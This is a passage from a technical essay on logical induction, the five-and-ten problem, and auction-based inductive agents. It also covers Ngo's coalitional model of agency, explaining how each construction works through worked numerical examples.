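Garrabrant and colleagues credit Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) with a similar use of prices as probabilities, and extend it to every sentence of a formal language. The language can express claims about numbers and programs, such as "program g returns 0 on input 7". A deductive process is a program that releases a finite list of established sentences each day and never withdraws any. In their standard example, the list for day n contains every sentence that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers.

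Each day, the market gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1. A price of 0.75 means the agent will pay or accept 75 cents for a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true.

A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day. It must be efficient, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It could take n³ steps, but not 2ⁿ. A strategy lists sentences and gives a formula for how many shares of each to buy or sell. The formula may use that day's prices and all earlier ones.

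A trader can therefore make money without judging whether any sentence is true. For example, it can compare the price of a sentence X with the price of "not not X", then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, in a quantity equal to the price difference. If X costs 40 cents and "not not X" costs 55 cents, the trader buys 0.15 shares of X and sells 0.15 shares of "not not X". It makes 2.25 cents without risk, because the two shares must have the same value. Traders like this one push the market towards consistency, whatever X is about.

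The formulas must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices never causes a jump in the number of shares traded. This is needed because prices and trades depend on each other. For example, a trader might buy shares in the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today" whenever the price is below 50 cents, and sell them otherwise. It would then trade at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. In effect, each trader can use the prices only to a limited precision.

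### Plausible wealth and the criterion

A trader may hold shares in a sentence that nobody has proved or refuted, so the theory needs a way to value them. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in a way that handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly. It is plausible on day n if it assigns "true" to every sentence released by then. Many plausible worlds are impossible, but only further proofs will rule them out. The trader's cash and shares have a total value in each plausible world, and these values are the trader's plausible net worth.

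A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worth, over all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. The trader never has more than $5 at risk. Once the proof appears, each new share costs 50 cents and is worth $1, so the trader's net worth grows without limit.

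A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of X at 20 cents and ten shares of Y at 30 cents, for $5 in all. If the deductive process later releases "X or Y", at least one of them is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10, even if the axioms never settle which one is true.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is called a logical inductor.

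The criterion weakens an older test of rationality. Classical arguments for probability theory require a rational person to be immune to every Dutch book, which is a set of bets that the person would accept but that together guarantee a loss. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the person doesn't know can make such a book, so only a logically omniscient person is safe. A logical inductor may lose some money to many traders, and only has to avoid unlimited losses to efficient traders whose own risk is limited.

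### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one from three subroutines.

*Budgeter* takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, and scales down trades as needed so that the trader can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. Suppose a trader started with $1 and has lost 75 cents in some plausible world. If it now proposes a trade that could lose another dollar in that world, Budgeter cuts the trade to a quarter of its size or less. Budgeter leaves a trader alone if its original trades would never have lost as much as b dollars, and stops it permanently if they would have.

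*TradingFirm* combines all the efficient traders into one. To list them, it pairs every program with every time limit of the permitted kind and cuts off any program that exceeds its limit. The k-th trader on the list joins on day k, so the firm handles only finitely many traders at a time. For each trader and each whole-dollar budget b, the firm includes a copy with that budget and multiplies the copy's trades by 2<sup>−(k+b)</sup>. The sum of b × 2<sup>−(k+b)</sup> over all k and b is 2, so the firm can never lose more than $2. If some trader exploits the market, at least one of its copies with a budget does too. The firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gain, which is still unlimited, so the firm also exploits the market.

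*MarketMaker* takes the firm's strategy for the day and finds prices at which the firm can make almost nothing. A rule could raise each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at that price, or lower it by the number it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. If the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it for nothing, and it can't profit from any of these.

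For example, the two traders from the simplified market could use continuous strategies in which, at price p, A demands 0.5 × (0.9 − p) shares and B demands 0.5 × (0.5 − p), where a negative number means selling. Together they demand 0.70 − p, so the rule turns any price p into p + (0.70 − p) = 0.70. At this price, which is again the weighted average of their opinions, A buys 0.1 shares and B sells 0.1.

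Exact fixed points may include prices that a program cannot write as fractions, so MarketMaker searches through all possible lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day n in any world. The firm's total gain therefore stays below $1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

### What the prices converge to

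The theorems follow from the criterion, so they hold for every logical inductor, however it sets its prices. They assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict those axioms.

By the convergence theorem, the price of every sentence settles towards a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, making up to 20 cents on each swing. The full proof needs a trader that never holds more than one share. A trader that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would profit on each round but risk more every time, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

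The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. In the limit, every theorem has price 1, every refutable sentence has price 0, and the price of "X or Y" is the sum of the two prices when X and Y exclude each other. *Market Logic I* points out that this result depends on assuming classical logic. This assumption is built into the market by letting traders bet on all the "and", "or" and "not" combinations of its sentences.

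If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price instead fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total, but there would always be a plausible world in which all its shares paid.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) also lists learning from observation among the consequences of the criterion. The language can include symbols that the axioms leave open, such as "the n-th sensor reading is 1". The limiting price of any string of readings is then at least a fixed fraction of the probability given by Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which considers every program that might produce the data and favours simpler ones. The deductive process can supply actual readings, but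 the traders must then be allowed to see them too, since no program can calculate them in advance.

### Learning before the proof arrives

An agent could satisfy the limit theorems by waiting for proofs and then updating its prices. The more useful results concern sentences whose proofs will not be found until much later.

The provability induction theorem states that if an efficient program writes out a series of theorems, the price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, let g be a very slow program that always returns 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms do not prove this in general. Running g would prove the sentence "g returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n", but this might take until day 2ⁿ. For large n, the market will still price the sentence near 1 by day n. If it kept underpricing such sentences, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof,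 collect the dollar and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's often true but unproven formulas after checking enough of them.

Prices also come to reflect relationships between computations. If exactly one of several sentences is true each time, their prices eventually add up to 1, even while nobody can tell which one is true. If g returns 0 whenever another program prints an error message, the price of "g returns 0" will eventually be at least as high as the price of "the program prints the error message". An agent can therefore use a quick computation as evidence about one it can't yet run.

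When no efficient method predicts a series of sentences, their price approaches the frequency with which they are true. An efficient trader can calculate the n-th digit of pi by day n, so market prices must come to reflect those digits. But no efficient trader can calculate the digits at positions given by the Ackermann function in time, because the function grows too fast. If these digits are unpredictable, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.10. In binary, the price of "this digit is a 1" would approach 0.50. This gives a principled reason to value a long series of bets on remote digits of pi as an ordinary bettor would, although the theorem does not fix the price of any single bet.

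Even an ideal market's record can look poor for long stretches if results arrive late. For example, a series of sentences might start with one that stands alone, followed by 10 that share a truth value, then 100 that share their own, and so on. If each group's truth value depends on a remote digit of pi, 0.50 is a sensible price throughout. Yet the prices will seem far too low after a long group of true sentences and far too high after a long group of false ones. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average error of the prices approaches zero for any selection of sentences in which an efficient program can determine each outcome before the market prices the next sentence.

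### Sentences about the market itself

A logical inductor is a program, so the formal language can describe its prices. The introspection theorem states that the inductor eventually prices these descriptions accurately. For example, if the price of a sentence on day n is clearly between 0.6 and 0.7, the inductor will eventually assign a price near 1, on the same day, to the claim that the sentence's price is in that range.

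Self-reference normally creates a paradox here. Suppose the n-th sentence in a series is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.80". If the price is below 0.80, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, so traders should buy. If the price is 0.80 or more, the sentence is false and traders should sell. By the paradox resistance theorem, the price on day n approaches 0.80 as n grows. It gets so close that efficient traders cannot tell which side of 0.80 it is on, and for them it is 80% likely to be just below. The same holds for any other fraction between 0 and 1.

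Similarly, suppose a friend could read a person's exact degree of belief in the claim "I believe this claim to a degree below 80%." Her degree of belief would hover around 80%. Players who try to predict each other face a similar circularity, and continuous trading lets at least their beliefs settle at stable values. Inductors also come to trust their own later prices, except on paradoxical sentences of this kind.

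Gödel proved that a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An inductor that relies on this theory can still learn to trust it to a limited extent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "no contradiction has a proof of f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n grows. Its probability for the unrestricted claim that no contradiction exists approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms don't settle that claim. The inductor can learn the same limited trust in a stronger theory, such as standard set theory, if that theory is consistent. It also learns to distrust inconsistent theories that an efficient program can list, long before anyone has found the contradictions.

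### Costs and arbitrary choices

None of these guarantees applies to any particular day. If someone set every price to 0 on day 23, the market would still count as a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days never allows unlimited profits. An agent also can't calculate how long it must wait for prices to become accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every provable sentence, a day after which the price will stay within a given distance of 1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any sentence is provable, by searching for a proof while checking whether the price drops too low after the computed day, and no program can decide provability in general.

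The algorithm is also too slow to use in practice. To check one set of candidate prices, it must work out the firm's gains for every combination of truth values of the sentences traded. With only 50 sentences, there are more than 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, and MarketMaker may have to reject a vast number of candidates before it finds suitable prices. In the long run, the algorithm has to run every efficient trader. It can't ignore those with tiny weights, because unlimited profits are still unlimited after being divided by a trillion.

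Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend logical inductors for practical use. They hope logical induction will inspire practical methods, as Solomonoff's predictor has. No computer can run that predictor, but its basic idea of rewarding accurate experts and penalising complicated ones is common in machine learning. No practical approximation of a logical inductor is known, and it is hard to see how one would keep the guarantees, which depend on including every trader. The theory also includes no method for choosing which questions are worth thinking about, so an agent with a decision to make could spend its time refining its beliefs about irrelevant ones.

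Giving traders less time would make the criterion easier to meet. The market would learn fewer patterns but could run faster. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows how to meet a harder criterion by using an ordinary inductor's prices only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, squaring the number each time. Even traders whose running time grows exponentially cannot exploit the resulting series, but the agent has to wait much longer between one set of prices and the next.

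Another difficulty is that early prices depend heavily on the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders, much as a Bayesian's early beliefs depend on the prior. Each place further down the list halves a trader's weight, so a trader listed 20 places later starts with about a millionth of the influence. Any order that includes every efficient trader satisfies the criterion. Two logical inductors with different lists can disagree for a very long time about the result of the same program, although both will eventually be right. They can disagree forever about sentences that the axioms don't settle.

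A research sequence that began in 2026 treats this freedom as a possible source of preferences. The order of the traders determines which patterns influence an inductor's beliefs first, and this could give it a stable character without a separate utility function. On this view, an agent that persistently takes a $5 bill when it could take a $10 bill may simply prefer the $5. This makes it hard to say what would count as a mistake, because any persistent behaviour could fit some preference.

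The sequence also proposes defining actions as predictions that come true because the agent makes them. But if deciding is just being uncertain about where one's own reasoning will lead, an inductor gradually loses its ability to decide as its prices settle. To reduce the computation required, the sequence suggests protecting the market only against simple traders and listing them in order of complexity. It leaves working out this approximation to future work.

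### Weight earned by results

Logical induction makes one part of Nesov's account precise. The algorithm can serve as the rule f in the notation reconstructed earlier, with a price in place of the action and the traders' strategies in place of the results. The agent adopts the algorithm before trading starts, and a trader loses influence only through bad trades, never because its advice is unwelcome. The rule also limits the harm a bad trader can do. To hold down the price of a provable sentence, a trader has to keep selling shares for less than they are worth until its budget runs out.

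A trader gains weight by being right about sentences, whereas a contract is useful if enough agents follow it. If R recommends joining the venture described earlier and few agents follow R, those who join lose out, even though R made no false prediction. A market could price the sentence "Q follows R", which would help P decide what to do. But P and Q would still have separate markets, which may give the same trader different weights, and the criterion does not require P's market to take account of Q's. Once R's result is known, both markets will move towards the same price for "R returns 'cooperate'", but this does not commit either agent to cooperating.

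*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes two further problems with using these prices to choose actions. One is that the theory provides no updatelessness for computations. Nesov's agents keep to a contract whatever its result, but a logical inductor's prices change when the result of a computation becomes known, and the theory provides no way to keep acting on the earlier prices.

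The other problem is that an agent never observes the results of actions it does not take. The deductive process eventually releases every theorem, whatever the market's prices were. But if a trader's bets convince an agent that some action would be disastrous, the agent will avoid the action and never test the bets. The trader then keeps its money and influence, even if it was wrong.

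## Influence over actions: markets and auctions inside an agent

An agent can assign good probabilities to mathematical statements and still act badly forever, because its actions determine which of its beliefs it tests. Garrabrant worked through the simplest case in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*.

### The five-and-ten problem

*5 and 10* describes one version of the difficulty, in which an agent that wants money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent supposes that it takes the $5. It then mistakes a fact about itself, that it always takes whatever is worth more, for evidence about the bills. It concludes that in that case the $5 must be worth more than the $10, so it should take the $5.

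Garrabrant's version needs no such slip. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate how much it will get if it takes each bill, and takes the bill with the higher estimate. Traders set these estimates with conditional bets, which count only if the agent takes that bill. To bet at a price of 0.3 that the agent will get $10 if it takes the $10 bill, a trader buys one share in "the agent takes the $10 bill and gets $10" and sells 0.3 shares in "the agent takes the $10 bill". If 0.3 is the market's conditional probability, the purchase costs as much as the sale brings in. If the agent then takes the $5 bill, both kinds of share are worthless and the trader has neither gained nor lost.

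Suppose one trader holds most of the market's wealth. It keeps the estimate for the $5 bill at $5, which is accurate, and the estimate for the $10 bill near zero, so the agent takes the $5 bill. The trader's bets on the $5 bill come out right and its bets on the $10 bill are void, so it can do the same the next day. A rival with an accurate estimate for the $10 bill couldn't profit from it, because the rival's bets on that bill would be void too. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient trader make unlimited gains at bounded risk, and this market meets that requirement even though the agent takes $5 every day.

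Sam Eisenstat noted in a comment that a suitably consistent inductor will take the $10 bill in this example if it gives probability 1 to whatever it has already proved. But the example stands for decisions in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience, and the trap remains in those decisions.

The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes an action whenever the market's probability that it will do so falls below a small number ε. This rule resembles Nesov's suggestion that an agent take any action it proves it will not take, but it uses a low probability instead of a proof. With exploration, the bets on the $10 bill are sometimes settled, the rich trader loses them, and the agent ends up taking the $10 bill in all but a fraction ε of rounds. One commenter asked whether the agent could just believe that each action had probability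 ε. Eisenstat replied that the trader would then lose nothing, because bets on an action are void unless the agent takes that action.

Exploration is risky, because an agent that explores 1% of the time will take a disastrous option about ten times in a thousand decisions. People often avoid this risk by assuming that the world is regular. A commenter on *What would I do?* observed that logic can't rule out a universe that rewards a person for diving into a sewer, and that nobody will find out because nobody will willingly dive.

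Exploration can also lead the agent to learn a worse policy. Suppose the agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and also receives $100 times the probability the market assigned to its taking the $5. An agent that reliably took the $5 would get $105. But the market sets its probability before the agent explores and can't predict when it will explore. So in any single round, taking the $10 bill earns $5 more than taking the $5 bill would have, whatever the market predicted. The agent learns to take the $10 bill and ends up with little more than $10. In the same way, it learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it. The opponent can't predict the agent's random defections, so the agent earns more from them than it would from cooperating. The opponent then learns to expect defection and defects too, which leaves both worse off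 than if they had cooperated.

### Recommendations, promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid forced exploration by limiting what a hypothesis can bet on. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it sees a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define rewards for options the agent does not pick. The agent tries to do well only in the current round.

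In every round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent likewise picks an option and attaches an estimate of its reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

1. No overestimation: the average of the agent's estimates minus its rewards, taken over all rounds so far, eventually stays below any positive number, however small.
2. Coverage: the agent rejects a hypothesis in a round when the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, there must be a set of test rounds, in which the agent took the recommended option, that justifies the rejections. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of reward minus promise over the test rounds so far, must sink without limit.

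The second condition applies to every hypothesis in a chosen class, usually all those computable within a given time limit. The agent need not test a hypothesis that outpromises it only finitely often. For example, if an agent can always choose between payoffs of 1/3 and 2/3, and has learned to take 2/3, it may ignore a hypothesis that recommends 1/3 and accurately promises 1/3.

Each condition is trivial to satisfy without the other. An agent could avoid overestimating by always taking the worst option and estimating 0, and it could avoid rejecting any hypothesis by always estimating 1. Together, the two conditions solve the five-and-ten problem. Count the $5 bill as a reward of 0.5 and the $10 bill as a reward of 1. Consider the hypothesis that always recommends the $10 bill and estimates a reward of 1. The reward matches this estimate in every test, so the hypothesis's record stays at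 0 and the agent may reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's own estimate must therefore be 1. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, so it takes the $10 bill in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

The rich trader that misled the logical inductor has no counterpart here. A hypothesis makes promises only about the option it recommends. It can't bet against other options, so a low forecast for an option can't keep the agent from trying it when another hypothesis recommends it.

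The theory also handles an offer that defeats every deterministic agent under the standard theory. One option pays 1/2, and the other, riskier option pays 1 if the agent's program takes the 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 0 whenever it takes the risky option, so any hypothesis that recommends it and promises a positive reward is wrong. The agent learns to take the 1/2 almost always, without having to estimate what the risky option would have paid.

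An even simpler theory, without promises, would fail if it favoured whichever policy had earned the highest average reward, as Oesterheld and colleagues explain. Suppose the agent picks one of several numbers each round and receives that number as its reward. A sensible policy always picks the largest number, while a silly one picks the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent happens to test the sensible policy when the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and the silly one when they are 0.6 and 0.9, the silly policy earns 0.6 and the sensible one only 0.4. Testing policies at random would remove this bias only if the agent's random choices were independent of its environment. Promises avoid the bias because a hypothesis can promise a different reward in each round, such as 0.4 in one and 0.9 in another.

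### Holding the auction

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder chooses the option, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance.

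In this example with invented numbers, three hypotheses compete over the two bills. Five starts with 2.00, recommends the $5 bill and promises 0.5. Ten starts with 0.45, recommends the $10 bill and promises 1. Boaster starts with 0.80, recommends the $5 bill and promises 0.8. Each receives an allowance of 0.10 at the end of a round.

| Round | Five bids | Ten bids | Boaster bids | Winner | Reward | Winner's wealth afterwards |
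|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | Boaster | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Boaster | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Ten | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | Ten | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Boaster overpays by 0.30 in round 1 and by 0.10 in round 2. At first, Ten doesn't have enough money to bid as much as it promises, but the allowance raises its bid to 0.65 by round 3, and after one win it can afford to bid 1 every time. Five starts with the most money, but this gives it no influence because it never bids more than it promises.

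A hypothesis that promised 1 for the $5 bill would be harder to stop. It would lose about half a unit with each win, but could win again once its allowance had built up. In the construction, the allowance shrinks over time. For example, the i-th hypothesis might receive 1/(n × i²) in round n. The total grows without limit, so every hypothesis eventually gets another chance, but the chances become rare. If the second hypothesis on the list needs another 0.5 before it can win, and last won in round 1,000, it has to wait until about round 7,400. By contrast, an agent that explores at a fixed rate keeps repeating its mistakes at that rate.

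The bookkeeping also explains why the agent meets both conditions. No hypothesis bids more than it owns, so the agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance. With the payments just described, that allowance is at most about 12 after 1,000 rounds and 24 after a million, so the average overestimation per round shrinks towards zero. For coverage, a hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid must have too little wealth to bid what it promises. Its total allowance grows without limit, so it must have lost an unlimited amount in rounds that it won, and those rounds serve as its tests.

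This takes far less computation than the logical induction algorithm. The agent considers only finitely many hypotheses at any one time, and needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves. It can't be quite as fast as they are, because then some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different action and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow this hypothesis, so it could never test it.

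Wealth also matters more in an auction than in a logical inductor. In *Towards a formal scientific epistemology*, Ngo compares a trader's wealth to how true its model of the world is, and suggests that truer models should have more influence on action. A commenter objected that the logical induction algorithm works with any starting budgets and never rules out a trader, whereas an auction can exclude a hypothesis that has run out of money. Ngo also notes a problem for any such market. Splitting a good theory's money equally among a hundred slight variants leaves each about as true as the original, but with only a hundredth of its influence.

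### Bets on pi and on predictors

Suppose that in round t the agent can bet on the binary digit of pi at position 2<sup>t</sup>, which pays 0 or 1, or take a sure payment x, which varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. It always keeps this promise, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2, say 0.49. If the agent can't predict these digits, its choice of test rounds is unrelated to them, and the hypothesis earns 0.5 per test on average. This is more than it promised, so its record climbs and the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49. The same holds for every other promise below 1/2, so in the limit the agent estimates at least the larger of x and 1/2. To earn that much on average, it has to bet on the digit when x is below 1/2 and take the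 sure payment when x is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

The general theorem concerns options whose payoffs look random to the agent. It assumes that no rule computable within a certain time limit can pick out rounds in which the payoffs average more or less than their stated means. It also assumes that the agent runs within this limit and that some hypothesis can compute the means. Under these assumptions, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those means. The theorem guarantees nothing about any single bet, so an agent may still badly misjudge the value of its first thousand bets on pi.

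When a predictor is involved, these agents usually act as evidential decision theory recommends, choosing the action that would be the best news. They learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem because a hypothesis that recommends one box and predicts a $1 million reward turns out to be right. They would also learn to pay the researcher who sends messages about a possible scandal. Whenever a message arrives, paying costs $100 million and refusing coincides with a loss of $150 million, so the hypothesis that recommends paying does better in every test. The auction rewards only results that follow a message, so it can't credit a hypothesis for messages that its advice would have prevented.

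Much of the literature on learning from rewards uses another standard, regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what it could have earned from the best option. Oesterheld and colleagues show that minimising regret can lead an agent to earn less. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses option A. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B always pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always chooses A earns 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, since B would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses B earns only 1/4 but has no regret, because both options pay 1/4 when p is 0.

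### Two such agents in a game

When two inductive agents play a game against each other repeatedly, each learns from its own rewards. A player's security level is the most it can guarantee with a fixed move, whatever the other player does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, this is 1, because a defector gets at least 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, which is game theorists' term for a result showing that almost any reasonable outcome is possible. If a pattern of joint moves, which may be a random mixture, gives each player more than its security level, then for any two classes of hypotheses there are inductive agents covering those classes whose joint moves occur with frequencies arbitrarily close to that pattern. Conversely, if the classes include at least the simplest fixed hypotheses, each agent's long-run average reward is at least its security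 level.

Mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 2, so two inductive agents can learn to cooperate almost always. An example with invented numbers illustrates the proof. Both players cooperate in 98% of rounds. In the other 2%, one player tests cooperating or defecting while the other defects, and the four combinations of tester and tested action are equally common. Each player receives 1.985 on average and always estimates 1.5, so neither overestimates. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and estimates a reward of 3 is tested only when the other player defects, so each test yields 1 and lowers its record by 2.

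These agents care only about the current round, unlike players in the usual folk theorem for repeated games, who cooperate today because they fear punishment tomorrow. Some well-known learning rules, such as regret learning, always end in mutual defection here. But the tests in the proof are very unrepresentative. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 1.9 would be right in 98% of rounds, but it also fails because the player tests it only when the other player defects. The coverage condition permits this because it does not require representative tests.

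The theorem also shows only that cooperative agents exist. In the proof, both players follow one random schedule that determines when to cooperate and when to test, and an unpredictable computation could replace the random source. This schedule is a contract in Nesov's sense, and the proof builds it into both agents from the start. The theorem does not imply that two agents with separate auctions would find such a schedule themselves. It also allows a pair that defects in 99% of rounds and earns 1.01 each.

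### Plans that take more than one step

The theory covers only decisions whose rewards arrive immediately. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* explores what goes wrong when a hypothesis needs several actions in a row. A rival could ruin the plan by slightly outbidding the hypothesis for one essential step. The auction could instead sell a whole series of actions for a single price, but it would then need a rule for later offers. If the owner of a series may refuse to sell, a bidder that starts out rich can buy long series of future actions cheaply and use the steady income to keep everyone else out.

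Forced sales can also make a better action lose the auction to a worse one. Suppose an action on day 1 leads to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3 of 15 after heads or 5 after tails. The action is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for it. But a second bidder can wait for the toss. After heads, it forces the first bidder to sell for 11, say, and keeps the other 4. After tails, it offers nothing. The first bidder then collects 11 or 5, an average of 8, so it should bid no more than 8 and will lose the auction to an action worth 9.

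Bids that depend on the coin would protect the sensible bidder, but the bidder would then have to track details that don't affect whether the action is worth taking. A separate prediction market could supply those details. This market would need some incentive to be accurate about questions that matter for action, but tying it too closely to the auction might bring back untested beliefs about actions the agent doesn't take.

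### Betting, bidding and voting

Ngo has sketched a larger model that combines a prediction market with an auction for actions and an election for values. The same traders take part in all three. They earn money by predicting the agent's future sensory experience and by taking actions that bring reward or raise the agent's expected future value. They spend it on control of the agent's actions for some number of steps, on votes about what the agent should reward, and on their own computation. Traders that do similar computations can save money by merging. Ngo called the model messy and hacky, and had no account of how merging would work. In a reply, Nesov suggested shared contracts as a way for such agents to coordinate.

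The model lets a trader profit from forecasting outcomes it also controls. One commenter argued that a trader's best strategy would then be to create as much chaos as possible, of a kind only that trader could predict. The trader would still have to win the auction for actions, and others could vote to give chaotic outcomes a low reward. But it could use its winnings from the prediction market to outbid them, so the model does not rule out this strategy.

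Another commenter worried that a rich trader would vote for a reward that it could easily earn, and then keep earning it. Ngo agreed that this can happen and thought it happens to people too, such as cult members who look for evidence that the cult is right. In Ngo's view, several features of the model make it less likely. Once reward is easy to get, other traders will bid up the price of the actions that produce it, so the rich trader has to find something that only it can do. Votes can have diminishing returns, so spending a hundred times as much buys far less than a hundred times the influence. Other traders also keep earning money from predictions. The rich trader could try to prevent this by making experience trivially predictable, perhaps by keeping the agent in a dark room, but most other traders would vote to give that outcome a very low reward.

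The commenter was not fully persuaded, objecting that a trader that already owned most of the money could choose an easy task, keep paying for the right to do it, and stay dominant even if others could do it equally well. Only exploration, or random gifts of money to other traders, would reliably end its dominance. In the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, by contrast, hypotheses compete for a reward that comes from outside, so a bad one eventually runs out of money. If the winners can redefine the reward, success in the auction no longer shows that their advice was good. Ngo did suggest anchoring the reward by subsidising certain traders, much as people seem to have a built-in concern with social status.

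In a 2025 essay, Ngo gives the reasons for this design as part of an approach he calls coalitional agency, which treats an agent as a group of smaller agents, each a fairly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. These smaller agents need rules under which none gains by misreporting its beliefs or goals. A weighted average of opinions doesn't meet this requirement, because a smaller agent can exaggerate to pull the average its way. Prediction markets suit beliefs because a trader can profit from any part of the future it can predict. Plans need an auction, because an agent that wants a complex plan to succeed has to control all of it. No later outcome could settle a bet about values, so Ngo proposes a vote. Newberry and Ord, who model moral decisions as those of a parliament, suggest a random ballot. Each voter's favourite wins with a probability equal to that voter's share of the votes,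 so no voter has a reason to name anything but its favourite.

Ngo conjectures that utility maximisers bargaining over how to decide together would often arrive at something like this arrangement, but describes the work as vague and tentative. The claim that a rational part never bids more than it expects to receive is a weak point. A reader pointed out that a part might overbid now to mislead others and profit later, and the single-round theory of Oesterheld and colleagues does not rule this out.

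Nesov objected that an agent needn't consist of a coalition. An ordinary agent could choose to listen to other agents, or to any computation, and so behave as their coalition would want. Ngo compared this to dropping companies from economics because individuals could sign separate contracts. A company's personnel policy governs thousands of relationships at once, and people fight over it in ways that are hard to see by examining one contract at a time. Nesov answered that this is no reason to define individuals as companies. The two accounts can describe the same agent, but they leave different things unexplained. Ngo's has definite rules for sharing out influence among the members of a coalition, whom it takes as given. Nesov's lets an agent choose whom to listen to but lacks a rule for choosing.

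### Actions as beliefs that come true

In a market with an auction attached, predicting and acting are separate activities. Ngo joins them in *Agents as webs of beliefs* by treating an action as a belief that comes true because the agent holds it, as the 2026 research sequence does. A person's nervous system responds to the belief "I will move my arm" by moving the arm. Other people can also make a belief come true, as when a candidate's sincere expectation of winning an election attracts helpers. This would explain why people often fail to do what they think best. Someone who believes that starting work would be a good idea may still predict, from long habit, that they won't start, and the prediction fulfils itself. A former drinker who builds an identity around being sober is strengthening the prediction that they won't drink.

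*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* extends the definition to goals, which it describes as things that the agent expects to happen and that depend on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal for someone about to drink a glass of water. "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it doesn't depend on the person's actions, and neither is "I will freeze", which depends on them but isn't expected. If every self-fulfilling belief counted as an action, "I will be hydrated" would be one too, since believing it helps to make it true. The post therefore reserves the word "action" for the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs through which all the agent's other beliefs affect its body. It acknowledges that its definition of a goal leaves out distant ambitions, such as an Olympic medal that a young athlete does not yet expect to win.

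Ngo uses a race to show why a goal can't simply be a belief held at an artificially high level. A runner has a 36% chance of winning with training and a 4% chance without it, and gives 25% to the prediction that they will train. The chance of winning is then

0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.12.

If the runner insists that the chance of winning is 28%, the other beliefs become consistent with this once the probability of training rises to 75%. But a runner who wants to win should train with certainty. If the runner insists on 50%, no probability of training can make the beliefs consistent, so some belief about the world has to become false.

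Ngo therefore replaces the fixed belief with a gentle upward pull on the probability of winning. Evidence holds the 36% and the 4% in place, but the probability of training is self-fulfilling at any value, so even a weak pull can raise it almost to 1. Ideally, the pull is weak enough to change actions without distorting any belief about the world. Ngo leaves open whether an agent built this way would find the best set of self-fulfilling beliefs or settle into the nearest one.

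### Trader order as preference

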